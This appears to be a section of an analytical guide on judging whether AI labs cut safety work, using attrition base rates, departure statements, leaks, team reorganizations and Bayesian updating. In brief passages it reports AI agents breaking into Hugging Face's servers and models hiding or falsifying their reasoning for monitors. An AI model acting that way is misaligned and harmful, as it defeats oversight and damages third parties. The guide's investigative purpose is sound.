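An investigator can also check how many of one year's safety authors publish again the next year. Many researchers don't publish every year even when they stay in the same job, so the comparison needs a base rate from the lab's own past. If 24 of every 40 authors usually publish another safety paper the following year, and this time only 12 do, the investigator should look up the other 28. Some will be working on long projects or on system cards. If most of the rest now write about making models more capable, or work somewhere else,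 that is much better evidence of a cut than the number of papers.

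## Interpreting departures and departure statements

People leave every lab, including labs whose safety teams are growing. The number of departures from safety teams should be considered separately from the reasons people give publicly for leaving, because the most widely read explanations can come from people who weren't on a safety team. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic drew more than 115 million views. But Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his resignation didn't reduce the safety teams' headcount.

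### How many departures to expect

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate the fraction of each company's hires who were still there two years later. If a fraction R stays for two years and the risk of leaving is constant, 1 − √R of the staff leave each year.

| Company | Still there after two years | Leave each year | Expected yearly exits from a team of 40 |
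|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 5 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 8 |

Chance alone produces a wide range around these averages. If people at OpenAI left independently of one another, a safety team of 40 would lose between 3 and 12 members in about 96% of years.

The rates are rough. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. They describe all staff in their first two years in a job, and a researcher who has been at a lab for six years may be more or less likely to leave. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention at OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to assess because the companies are so small and young.

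*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data that can be used to check SignalFire's. Zeki tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 of them for each one who left, and its research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. If g is yearly growth and r is the number of arrivals per departure, then g/(r − 1) is the share of the starting headcount that left. For OpenAI that is 0.97/4.7, or about 21%. Because the staff nearly doubled during the year, it is only about 14% of the average headcount. SignalFire's 18% is between the two. For Anthropic, which hired 22 people per departure, the same calculation gives 4% to 7%, well below SignalFire's 11%, so it is worth trying more than one base rate.

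Losses that sound severe can be ordinary. Nolan describes heavy losses from the Google DeepMind group behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The 2021 AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, and 13 of them had left by August 2026. At SignalFire's rate for Google DeepMind, about 13 of 29 employees would leave in five years.

### Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI

Goldman reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16, as estimated by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April. By his estimate, about 14 people, or 47%, had left during roughly eight months of 2024. Goldman names eight of them, in addition to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team.

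At OpenAI's usual rate of attrition, the expected number of departures in eight months is:

30 × (1 − 0.67^(8/24)) ≈ 3.7

The actual number of departures was nearly four times what the base rate predicts. If each person had independently had a 12.5% chance of leaving, the probability of 14 or more departures would be about one in 200,000. Even if the true attrition rate were twice as high, the probability would be under 1%. The result also doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's round numbers being exact. If there had been 27 people at the start and 18 at the end, nine would have left, while the base rate predicts about three.

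It is less clear whom Kokotajlo's count of 16 includes. If he counted only those who remained of the original 30, he left out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime, and the team shrank by fewer than 14. If the 16 includes new hires, more than 14 people left. Kokotajlo had also been gone for four months by then and presumably relied on friends who still worked there.

### Why people leave together

The probability of one in 200,000 greatly overstates how surprising the departures are, because colleagues don't decide independently. Suppose the 30 people belonged to six groups of five, and each group either stayed or left as a whole, with the same 12.5% chance of leaving. The expected number of departures would still be 3.7, but the probability of losing at least 14 people, which would take three groups, would be about 3%. Members of real teams don't always stay or leave together, so the right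 probability is somewhere between the two.

If 20 teams each had a 3% chance of such a loss, there would also be about a 45% chance that at least one suffered it, and news coverage would focus on that team.

People follow managers and close colleagues out of a lab. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, left after the departure of Miles Brundage, a senior colleague and close collaborator, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. This also happens outside safety. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed.

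A crisis can affect a whole team at once. Kokotajlo had been thinking of leaving OpenAI before its board fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and said that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". A rival's job offers can also affect a whole team. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Many people also wait for a vesting date or a chance to sell their shares, and then leave in the same month. Current and former staff told Nolan that the prospect of getting stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public was drawing people away from Google DeepMind.

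Some of these moves have little to do with how a lab treats safety. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024 and then joined Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Weng left the startup in the summer of 2026, citing health reasons, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counts Weng as the fourth founder to leave the startup within a year.

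Comparing safety departures with those of the lab's other researchers over the same months helps separate these causes, as it does with job postings and papers. If 14 of 30 safety researchers and 90 of 200 other researchers leave, the lab has a general problem. If only 20 of the others leave, something is affecting safety staff in particular, though that could be a rival recruiting for its own safety team.

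OpenAI's departures in the summer of 2026 show why the size of the team matters as much as the names of those who left. By mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed four exits: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. But if about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, as Zico Kolter's evidence suggests, SignalFire's rate implies about three departures every month. Four exits is therefore unremarkable, and the press probably missed some junior departures, but the seniority of these four was unusual. Losing several leaders at once is a reason to check whether their successors have the same powers, which can't be determined by counting exits.

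### Replacements and transfers

A team's size depends on how many people it hires, how many leave the lab, and how many transfer in or out. News coverage concentrates on the people who leave the lab, whether they quit or lose their jobs. Suppose a safety team of 40 has ten such departures in a year, hires nine people, gains six from other departments, and loses two to product work. It ends the year with 43 people. Another team of 40 that has only three departures but hires nobody and lends eight people to a product launch ends with 29, and reporters may not notice the drop.

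Google DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures among researchers and engineers fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in mid-2026, but their number was still growing. Internal transfers can matter more than arrivals or departures. The Financial Times reported that the company had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors within a year, so the original team would have largely broken up even if nobody had quit.

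Kokotajlo said that at OpenAI in 2024, some of the remaining AGI safety staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. They still count as safety staff under a definition based on people's main work.

The quality of replacements is harder to record. Replacing five researchers with six years' experience each with five new graduates keeps the headcount the same but loses knowledge of old models, past failures and whom to call before a launch. A column for years at the lab would at least show the change.

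### Sorting what people report

Departure statements range from a few lines of thanks to an account of a refused request that includes the date. An investigator can sort the claims in a statement by what each is evidence of.

| Claim | Example | Bearing on deprioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Denied resources | The lab halved the team's compute in March | Direct |
| Lost authority | The team used to approve launches and now only comments on them | Direct |
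| Poor culture | Staff rush, or hesitate to disagree | Indirect |
| Fear of AI itself | Nobody knows how to control what the labs are building | None |
| Personal reasons | Health, family or a better offer | None |

Fear of AI could be entirely justified even at a lab that doubled its safety team last year. A poor culture may lead to cuts or result from them, but it can also persist for years while staff and budgets grow.

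Departure statements should be sorted by claim rather than by person. Kokotajlo, for example, told Goldman that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, which is a fear about AI. But Kokotajlo also described safety staff as "increasingly marginalized" and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Those claims are about authority, and they would be stronger if Kokotajlo had named a paper that OpenAI blocked. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its record and supported "rigorous debate", but neither confirmed nor denied these claims.

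A claim that a lab spends too little on safety is easily confused with a claim that it spends less than before. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to "underinvest in safety". That could be true even if a company's safety budget had grown every year. Benton did not report a fall in the team's staff, compute or authority, and said the problem was not about any particular company.

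A claim repeated in several sources can look like several claims. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman, Obsolete and The Next Web's account of Heidecke's exit two years later all quote this remark, but it is one statement and should be recorded once.

### The resignations of 2026

In mid-February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails had publicly quit leading labs within a week. The two statements that drew the most attention were from Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from several crises and that it was hard to act on one's values. Hitzig objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither complained that a safety team had lost people or compute. A few resignations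 in one week across two companies of that size are also well within the normal rate.

Coxon's resignation in September is mostly a case of fear of AI. Coxon's post, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward self-improving superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, only inadequate given the pressure around it. Coxon had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so Coxon could describe the pace of the race at first hand. A claim from Coxon about safety staffing would have come from someone who worked near the safety teams but not on them.

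David Robinson was much closer to safety work. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, he called the company's culture broken and argued that fixing problems after they appear "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

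Most of Robinson's statement is a complaint about culture. The part that comes close to resources is the claim that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. A lab can cut testing time without losing any employees. An investigator could ask testers how many weeks they had with each model before launch, and whether that number had fallen. A drop from six weeks to two, for example, would support treating Robinson's complaint as evidence of a cut.

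The latest of these statements criticizes Anthropic but contains evidence against a cut there. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), from November, explains Shaya Zarkesh's decision to leave Anthropic about three months earlier. Zarkesh had led a team that built research infrastructure, so this was not a safety departure either. Zarkesh accuses Anthropic of speeding up the race and of distrusting its competitors too much, but also credits the company with moving "a substantial number of capabilities researchers towards safety", which could easily outweigh a few resignations.

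Critics have little reason to invent facts that favor a company, so this remark deserves more weight than the same words in a press release. But it includes no number or date, and the move may have happened after Zarkesh left. The letter is unfavorable to Anthropic on authority, since Zarkesh also objects that the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

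On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company gave few details.

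The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed the letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

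Three people out of about 200 is 1.5% of headcount, roughly one month's normal attrition. The dispute matters for judging whether the safety teams lost authority. If OpenAI's account is right, three employees broke a rule that would apply to anyone, and the safety teams have the same powers as before. If the researchers' account is right, safety staff can no longer tell outside evaluators things they used to, which is a real loss of authority. Both sides have an interest in their version, and nobody outside has seen the material the researchers shared.

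Later events could help settle the question. OpenAI might fill the three posts with people who have the same duties, or leave them empty. Safety staff might keep talking to METR directly, or have to go through lawyers. What happens on either point would be better evidence than a closer reading of the two statements.

### When outsiders urge staff to leave

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal to researchers at the frontier labs. *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026) acknowledges real reasons to stay, chiefly that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that the labs' safety efforts are failing to slow a dangerous race. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and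 Germany.

People who leave because of the appeal will do so whether or not their lab has cut anything, which makes later departures harder to interpret. Suppose a team loses an average of six people in a normal year and 12 in a year when the lab cuts its resources. If the number of departures follows a Poisson distribution, 12 departures are about ten times as likely with a cut as without one. If the appeal persuades an average of four more people to leave in either case, the averages rise to ten and 16, and 12 departures become slightly more likely without a cut than with one.

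The lab's response to departures matters more than the departures themselves. A lab that leaves the posts empty has cut its safety work, whatever people's reasons for leaving, while one that refills them has lost little besides some experience.

Bengio also wrote that the labs had deprioritized safety research. That is an outsider's judgment, and an employee who quotes it when quitting has not confirmed it. After October 2026, investigators should ask departing employees what they saw themselves before asking whether they agree with Bengio.

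### What keeps people quiet

Silence after a departure from OpenAI used to reveal almost nothing, because former employees had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Within days of the report, OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

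This makes it risky to compare statements from before and after that month. If five people left OpenAI's safety teams in 2023 and none criticized the company, but three of the five who left in 2025 did, conditions might have worsened, or the later group might have been free to talk.

Equity can keep people quiet even without a contract. A former employee with stock in a company that is about to go public loses money if public criticism lowers the stock's value. Coxon left two months before any of his equity vested and told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right or knew how the safety teams were funded.

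Duties of confidentiality are likely to survive every reform, and they restrict the most useful claims most. A researcher can safely write that the culture is broken, but writing "my team's compute fell from 4% to 2%" discloses information the lab wants to keep from its rivals. Some vague complaints about culture may therefore be specific complaints about resources, reworded to be safe to publish. An investigator shouldn't assume so, but can ask questions the person can answer without revealing secrets, such as whether the team was larger or smaller when they left than a year earlier.

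A departing employee's next job also shapes what they say. Someone who joins a rival's safety team has a reason to think well of the rival, and someone who hopes to return, as Weng apparently did, has a reason to leave politely. Benton was joining METR, which examines labs partly through access they grant, and so had reason both to stress the need for outside checks and to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic. A record of a departure statement should include the person's next job, though these incentives don't make the statement false.

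### Those who leave and those who stay

People who leave a safety team have seen its work from inside and no longer depend on the lab for a salary. Leaving also changes some people's judgment. Zarkesh described noticing the extent of "my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving Anthropic, and Bengio admits to years of similar reasoning about AI research. In Kokotajlo's view, the majority's opinions and the staff's incentives decided what seemed reasonable at OpenAI.

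People who leave a team are not a random sample of it. Suppose 12 people in a team of 40 think it is being starved of resources, and half of them quit, along with a seventh of the other 28. Six of the ten leavers, or 60%, would then report that the team was starved, though only 30% of the team believed it. What leavers know also goes out of date, and they may mix it with what they hear after leaving. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations in the three months before the letter, many with journalists and employees of rival labs. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that these conversations changed Zarkesh's view of OpenAI and of Altman. The new view may well reflect better judgment, but it isn't testimony about Anthropic.

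Those who stay know what happened next: whether the lab filled the vacancies, and whether the new manager wins arguments. They also have salaries, unvested equity and colleagues to consider, so their praise is weak evidence. Their criticism is stronger, because they have more to lose by it. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), several employees who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns. Curi attributes this kind of boldness to a shortage of elite researchers, which gives the best of them great leverage over their employers. A junior tester is easier to replace, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made even senior people more careful. (Current staff who speak anonymously raise further problems, which belong with leaks.)

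The most useful witness may be someone who left for a reason unrelated to the job, such as a partner's work in another city, because that person has inside knowledge and no more of a grievance than the average team member. Such people seldom write open letters, so an investigator has to find them through the roster. The investigator should ask them the same questions they ask the critics and those who stayed: how many people were on the team, how much compute it had, which decisions it could block, and when any of that changed.

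## Weighing leaks and reported reorganizations

Current lab employees may know how much compute a safety team got last month, or who overruled its objection to a launch, but they rarely disclose this under their own names. The public usually learns it from a journalist who doesn't name the source, so readers have to judge the information without knowing who supplied it.

### Grading each claim

The claims in a leak are best graded one at a time, because the same article may contain both a recording and a guess. Documents and recordings are the strongest support, provided the journalist has checked that they are real, followed by accounts from people who saw the events themselves. How the sources know matters more than how many there are. Five employees who heard about a cut from the same colleague count as only one source, so they are weaker evidence than two who attended the meeting where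 a manager announced it.

Specific figures help because other people can check them. If a source says a team fell from 30 people to seven, others can check that against a roster, but a claim that the team is "starved" is too vague to test. A vague claim may still be true, since the source may have left out an exact figure to avoid being identified.

People leak for many reasons, such as to stop a reorganization or win an argument with a manager. A source's motive affects what they leave out, even if what they say is true. Someone who reports that a team lost 10 people may not mention that a neighboring team gained 12. Journalists can have conflicts of interest too. Platformer disclosed in its article on OpenAI's mission alignment team that the columnist's boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor.

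Platformer's March 2023 article *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is a good one to practice on. It covers the ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles. The team is a borderline case under most definitions of safety work, but its closure is unusually well documented.

| Claim | Support | Microsoft's position | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
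| Top executives wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands very quickly | Recording of a meeting | No reported denial | Strong |
| Microsoft closed the team | Accounts of the call that announced it | Thanked the team for its past work | Strong |
| The team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after October 2022 | Probably employees | No reported denial | Moderate |
| Microsoft launched an image generator without two safeguards the team had proposed | Internal memo for the proposals, employees for the outcome | Said it modified the tool before launch | Disputed |
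| Leaders lost interest in long-term thinking | Team members' impressions | Said its investment in such work was growing | Weak |

A claim with a high grade is probably true, but it may not be good evidence of a cut. The recording proves that Microsoft's managers were under pressure to move fast, but the staff numbers, though less certain, are better evidence about resources.

### Tracing a story to its source

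News of a closure can appear in a dozen outlets and still come from one reporter's sources. Meyer's (2023) Fortune article on the Microsoft closure, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, credited Platformer with the news and quoted the statement Microsoft had given Platformer, so the Fortune and Platformer articles count as one report.

The Financial Times' disputed story about OpenAI's Preparedness team spread in the same way. The Next Web repeated it without asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted it should have. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, stated as fact that the team had been closed, two days before The Next Web published OpenAI's denial. Counting all three as separate confirmations would give the Financial Times' sources triple weight.

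Retelling also introduces errors. In 2024, heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI had dissolved its AGI Readiness team, but called the team an "advisory board" in its opening line. A reader might have looked for outside advisers instead of employees. An investigator should trace each story back to the first report and count another outlet as confirmation only if it has its own sources or documents.

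### Reading the company's reply

A company's reply is most useful when it addresses the specific claim. Microsoft told Platformer that "over the past six years" it had increased the number of people in its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for its principles. That could be true even if the number rose for five years and fell in the sixth. OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the Preparedness team did not contradict the Financial Times' account of who had taken over the work. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether the change counted as disbanding the team.

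An investigator can ask the company a specific question, such as how many of the team's former members still spend most of their time on the same work. A refusal is weak evidence, because companies refuse to answer most such questions.

### What can happen to a dissolved team

When a lab dissolves a team, the members may keep doing the same work elsewhere in the lab, join product teams or leave the company. Suppose a lab breaks up a safety team of 20. Eight people continue their research in another department, seven join product teams and spend one day a week on safety, and five quit. The lab now has the equivalent of 9.4 full-time people working on safety (8 + 7 × 0.2), down from 20. It could still truthfully announce that 15 of the 20 continue to contribute to safety.

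Moving safety staff into product teams can improve their work. The Next Web points out that a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on, while people who sit with the engineers can fix problems as they arise. But a product manager then sets the safety staff's deadlines and judges their performance, so safety may get lower priority when a launch is late. Reorganization announcements seldom contain enough detail to tell which will happen.

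It is therefore worth checking again after three months and after twelve.

| Question | After three months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Where did each member go? | New team and manager | Share of time still spent on safety |
| Who leads the work? | A named person, and that person's boss | Whether that person is still in the job |
| Does the agenda still produce results? | Usually too early to tell | Papers or tests that use models released since the change |
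| Who can delay a release? | The lab's written rules | Any actual delay, and who ordered it |

Former members and current colleagues are often more reliable sources on the first two questions than their online profiles, which may be months out of date.

### Microsoft and Meta

At Microsoft, cuts to the ethics and society team began in October 2022, when a reorganization reduced it to about seven people. Most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of the work would happen inside product teams. The remaining members later said they were too few to carry out their plans easily.

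Someone checking in January 2023 would have found the small team still in place and Montgomery's assurance apparently holding. On March 6, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team, so a check at twelve months would have revealed the cut.

The layoffs were part of a round that affected 10,000 people, fewer than one in 20 of Microsoft's employees. The ethics and society team lost everyone it had left, so the company-wide round alone doesn't explain the closure. But the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, survived, and Platformer counted three Microsoft groups still working on responsible AI. The evidence is strong that Microsoft deprioritized this team, but much weaker that it deprioritized responsible AI work across the company, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how much of that work the transferred staff kept doing.

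Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Verdict reports that most members joined the company's generative AI product team, then nine months old, and the rest went to AI infrastructure. The stated aim was to put more resources into generative AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, spokesperson Jon Carvill said that Meta would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the members would still support such work across the company.

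Those statements identify the departments people joined but not their jobs there. A researcher on the generative AI team might work on making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests or on making it more popular. Little seems to have become public since then about what these people went on to do. Without that information, Meta's case is evidence that a central team lost its independence, but only weak evidence that less safety work got done.

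Similar names can also cause confusion. Fortune (2022) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in products such as Facebook and Instagram. This was a different team, disbanded more than a year earlier. An investigator who mistook the two teams for one would miss a closure, and one who found several articles about each team might count the same closure more than once.

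### Two closures at OpenAI

The best account of the end of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team comes from Brundage, who led it. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote in October 2024 that the team's economic researchers would report to the company's new chief economist and that the remaining staff would move to other teams. Some projects would transfer to the Mission Alignment team, which Joshua Achiam was then building.

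In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) treated Brundage's exit as another loss for safety at the company. Brundage said he left because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He also wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture. In a statement to CNBC that NBC DFW carried, OpenAI said it fully supported his decision. According to heise online, OpenAI gave no reason for dissolving the team.

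Later evidence about the work is mixed. Rosie Campbell, one of Brundage's colleagues, left within weeks and told coworkers that there no longer seemed to be a place at OpenAI for that kind of policy research. Zico Kolter testified in the 2026 court case that other teams were doing some of the dissolved team's research. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* covers the economists' work after the move, but it summarizes another outlet's reporting, so it is only a lead to follow up.

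A twelve-month check in October 2025 would have found the Mission Alignment team in place and Achiam in charge. A few months later OpenAI dissolved that team too and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. By August 2026 Achiam had left the company. Any AGI Readiness projects that went to Mission Alignment had therefore lost their second team in about 15 months. If a project moves to a new team, the investigator should restart the twelve-month count whenever that team changes.

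Mission Alignment's twelve-month check falls in early 2027. An investigator could trace the team's seven members in an afternoon. The closure probably removed little formal authority, since there are no reports that the team could block a launch. Brundage's role was likewise to advise executives and the board.

The Preparedness team matters more for authority, and its three-month check came due at the end of October 2026. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, stayed at OpenAI in a narrower job, working on AI that improves itself. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, now oversees the team's former work. It is still unclear who can delay a release, because OpenAI hasn't said who slowed its next model in August. The company also shut down Sora, its video app, while streamlining that year, so its closures weren't limited to safety work.

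### A leak about danger

A leak can have many good sources and still reveal nothing about resources. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Axios that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. The models have become difficult to control in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it for monitors. Some insiders expect to find a solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

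The Axios article is better evidence about whether safety resources match the risks, which is the EU Code's standard, than about whether either company cut those resources, because it does not report that a safety team lost people, compute or authority.

The sources came closest to describing deprioritization when they said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but that was a prediction. Several employees also had the impression that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If the sources had said that executives released a particular model despite a written objection from the safety team, they would have been making a claim about authority that other employees could confirm or deny.

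Both companies' replies suggest more caution. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Companies tend to describe themselves favorably, but a delay is a specific event that an outside evaluator could verify.

### Reviews by outsiders with access

Independent reviewers can examine internal evidence under their own names, and readers can learn the terms of their work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report but no other internal material. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted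 the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public version could not have discovered.

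More access helps but doesn't remove every doubt. Anthropic gave METR the private report and a large amount of other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In its related assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

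Neither review measured a safety budget. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent certain harms. None covers the safety teams' headcount or compute. If risk is low because models are weak, a lab could halve its safety team and still find that risk is low. Weak monitoring might result from too few staff, but also from immature technology or a reluctance to slow down researchers.

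Evaluators with broader access could check leaks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's. If someone leaked that a safety team had lost half its compute in March, an evaluator with such access could look at the records and, with Anthropic's consent, report whether the claim was roughly right.

### Who can speak, and to whom

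Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but mostly ones the public won't see. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers' employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or an authorized colleague. They need reasonable cause to believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's rules for frontier AI. The company can't punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

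Many safety researchers should qualify for protection under SB 53, but a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon probably would not. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports, so it would not obviously have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

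Cutting a safety team is usually legal, which limits how much outsiders can learn about resources through these protections. The main exception is when a lab breaks its own promises, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A covered employee could report a lab that fell short of a specific staffing promise, but would have a much harder case against a lab that had promised only "appropriate resources".

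The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, can protect a person who speaks publicly, including to the press, after official channels have failed to act in time or when the public faces imminent danger. The person must suspect a breach, so an employee who only thinks the safety budget is too small would be taking a risk by speaking out.

Safer official channels may reduce the number of leaks, since some employees who would once have called a reporter can now contact the attorney general. A year without press reports is therefore weaker evidence that nothing happened if it falls after January 2026 than if it falls before. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of covered employees' reports. Because the summary combines reports, it may show that safety staff at frontier developers are reporting more concerns, but not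 which labs they work for.

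## Combining the signals into one estimate

The five signals for a lab will often conflict. Job postings might be steady and papers slightly down while an unusual number of people have left. To reach one conclusion, an investigator can estimate how much more probable each signal would be if the lab had cut safety work than if it had not. The investigator can then combine these estimates using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

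### Hypothesis, rivals and prior

The hypothesis is the question chosen at the start, restated as a claim that is either true or false. For an invented lab with a safety team of 40, the hypothesis is that the lab cut safety's share of its research staff, or of its R&D compute, by at least a fifth during 2026.

The next step is to list other explanations for the signals, such as a company-wide hiring freeze, a stricter publication policy, a rival's job offers or chance. A signal is evidence of a cut only if a cut explains it better than the alternatives do.

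The investigator then sets a prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis before looking at the signals. It is best to start from a base rate. For example, if the outcome is fairly well known for a combined 25 past years at the lab's peers, and five of those years included a cut this large, the prior is 20%. A rate compiled from news stories will probably be too high, because years without cuts rarely make the news.

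A lab's own history may justify a different prior. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the July 2026 merger as the latest in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams at OpenAI, which is a reason to use a higher prior for that company. But an event used to raise the prior can't also count as a signal.

### The formula

The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives the rule in this form. If p is the prior probability of a cut, s is a signal and LR is the signal's likelihood ratio, the steps are:

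Prior odds = p/(1 − p)

LR = P(s | cut)/P(s | no cut)

Posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Posterior probability = posterior odds/(1 + posterior odds)

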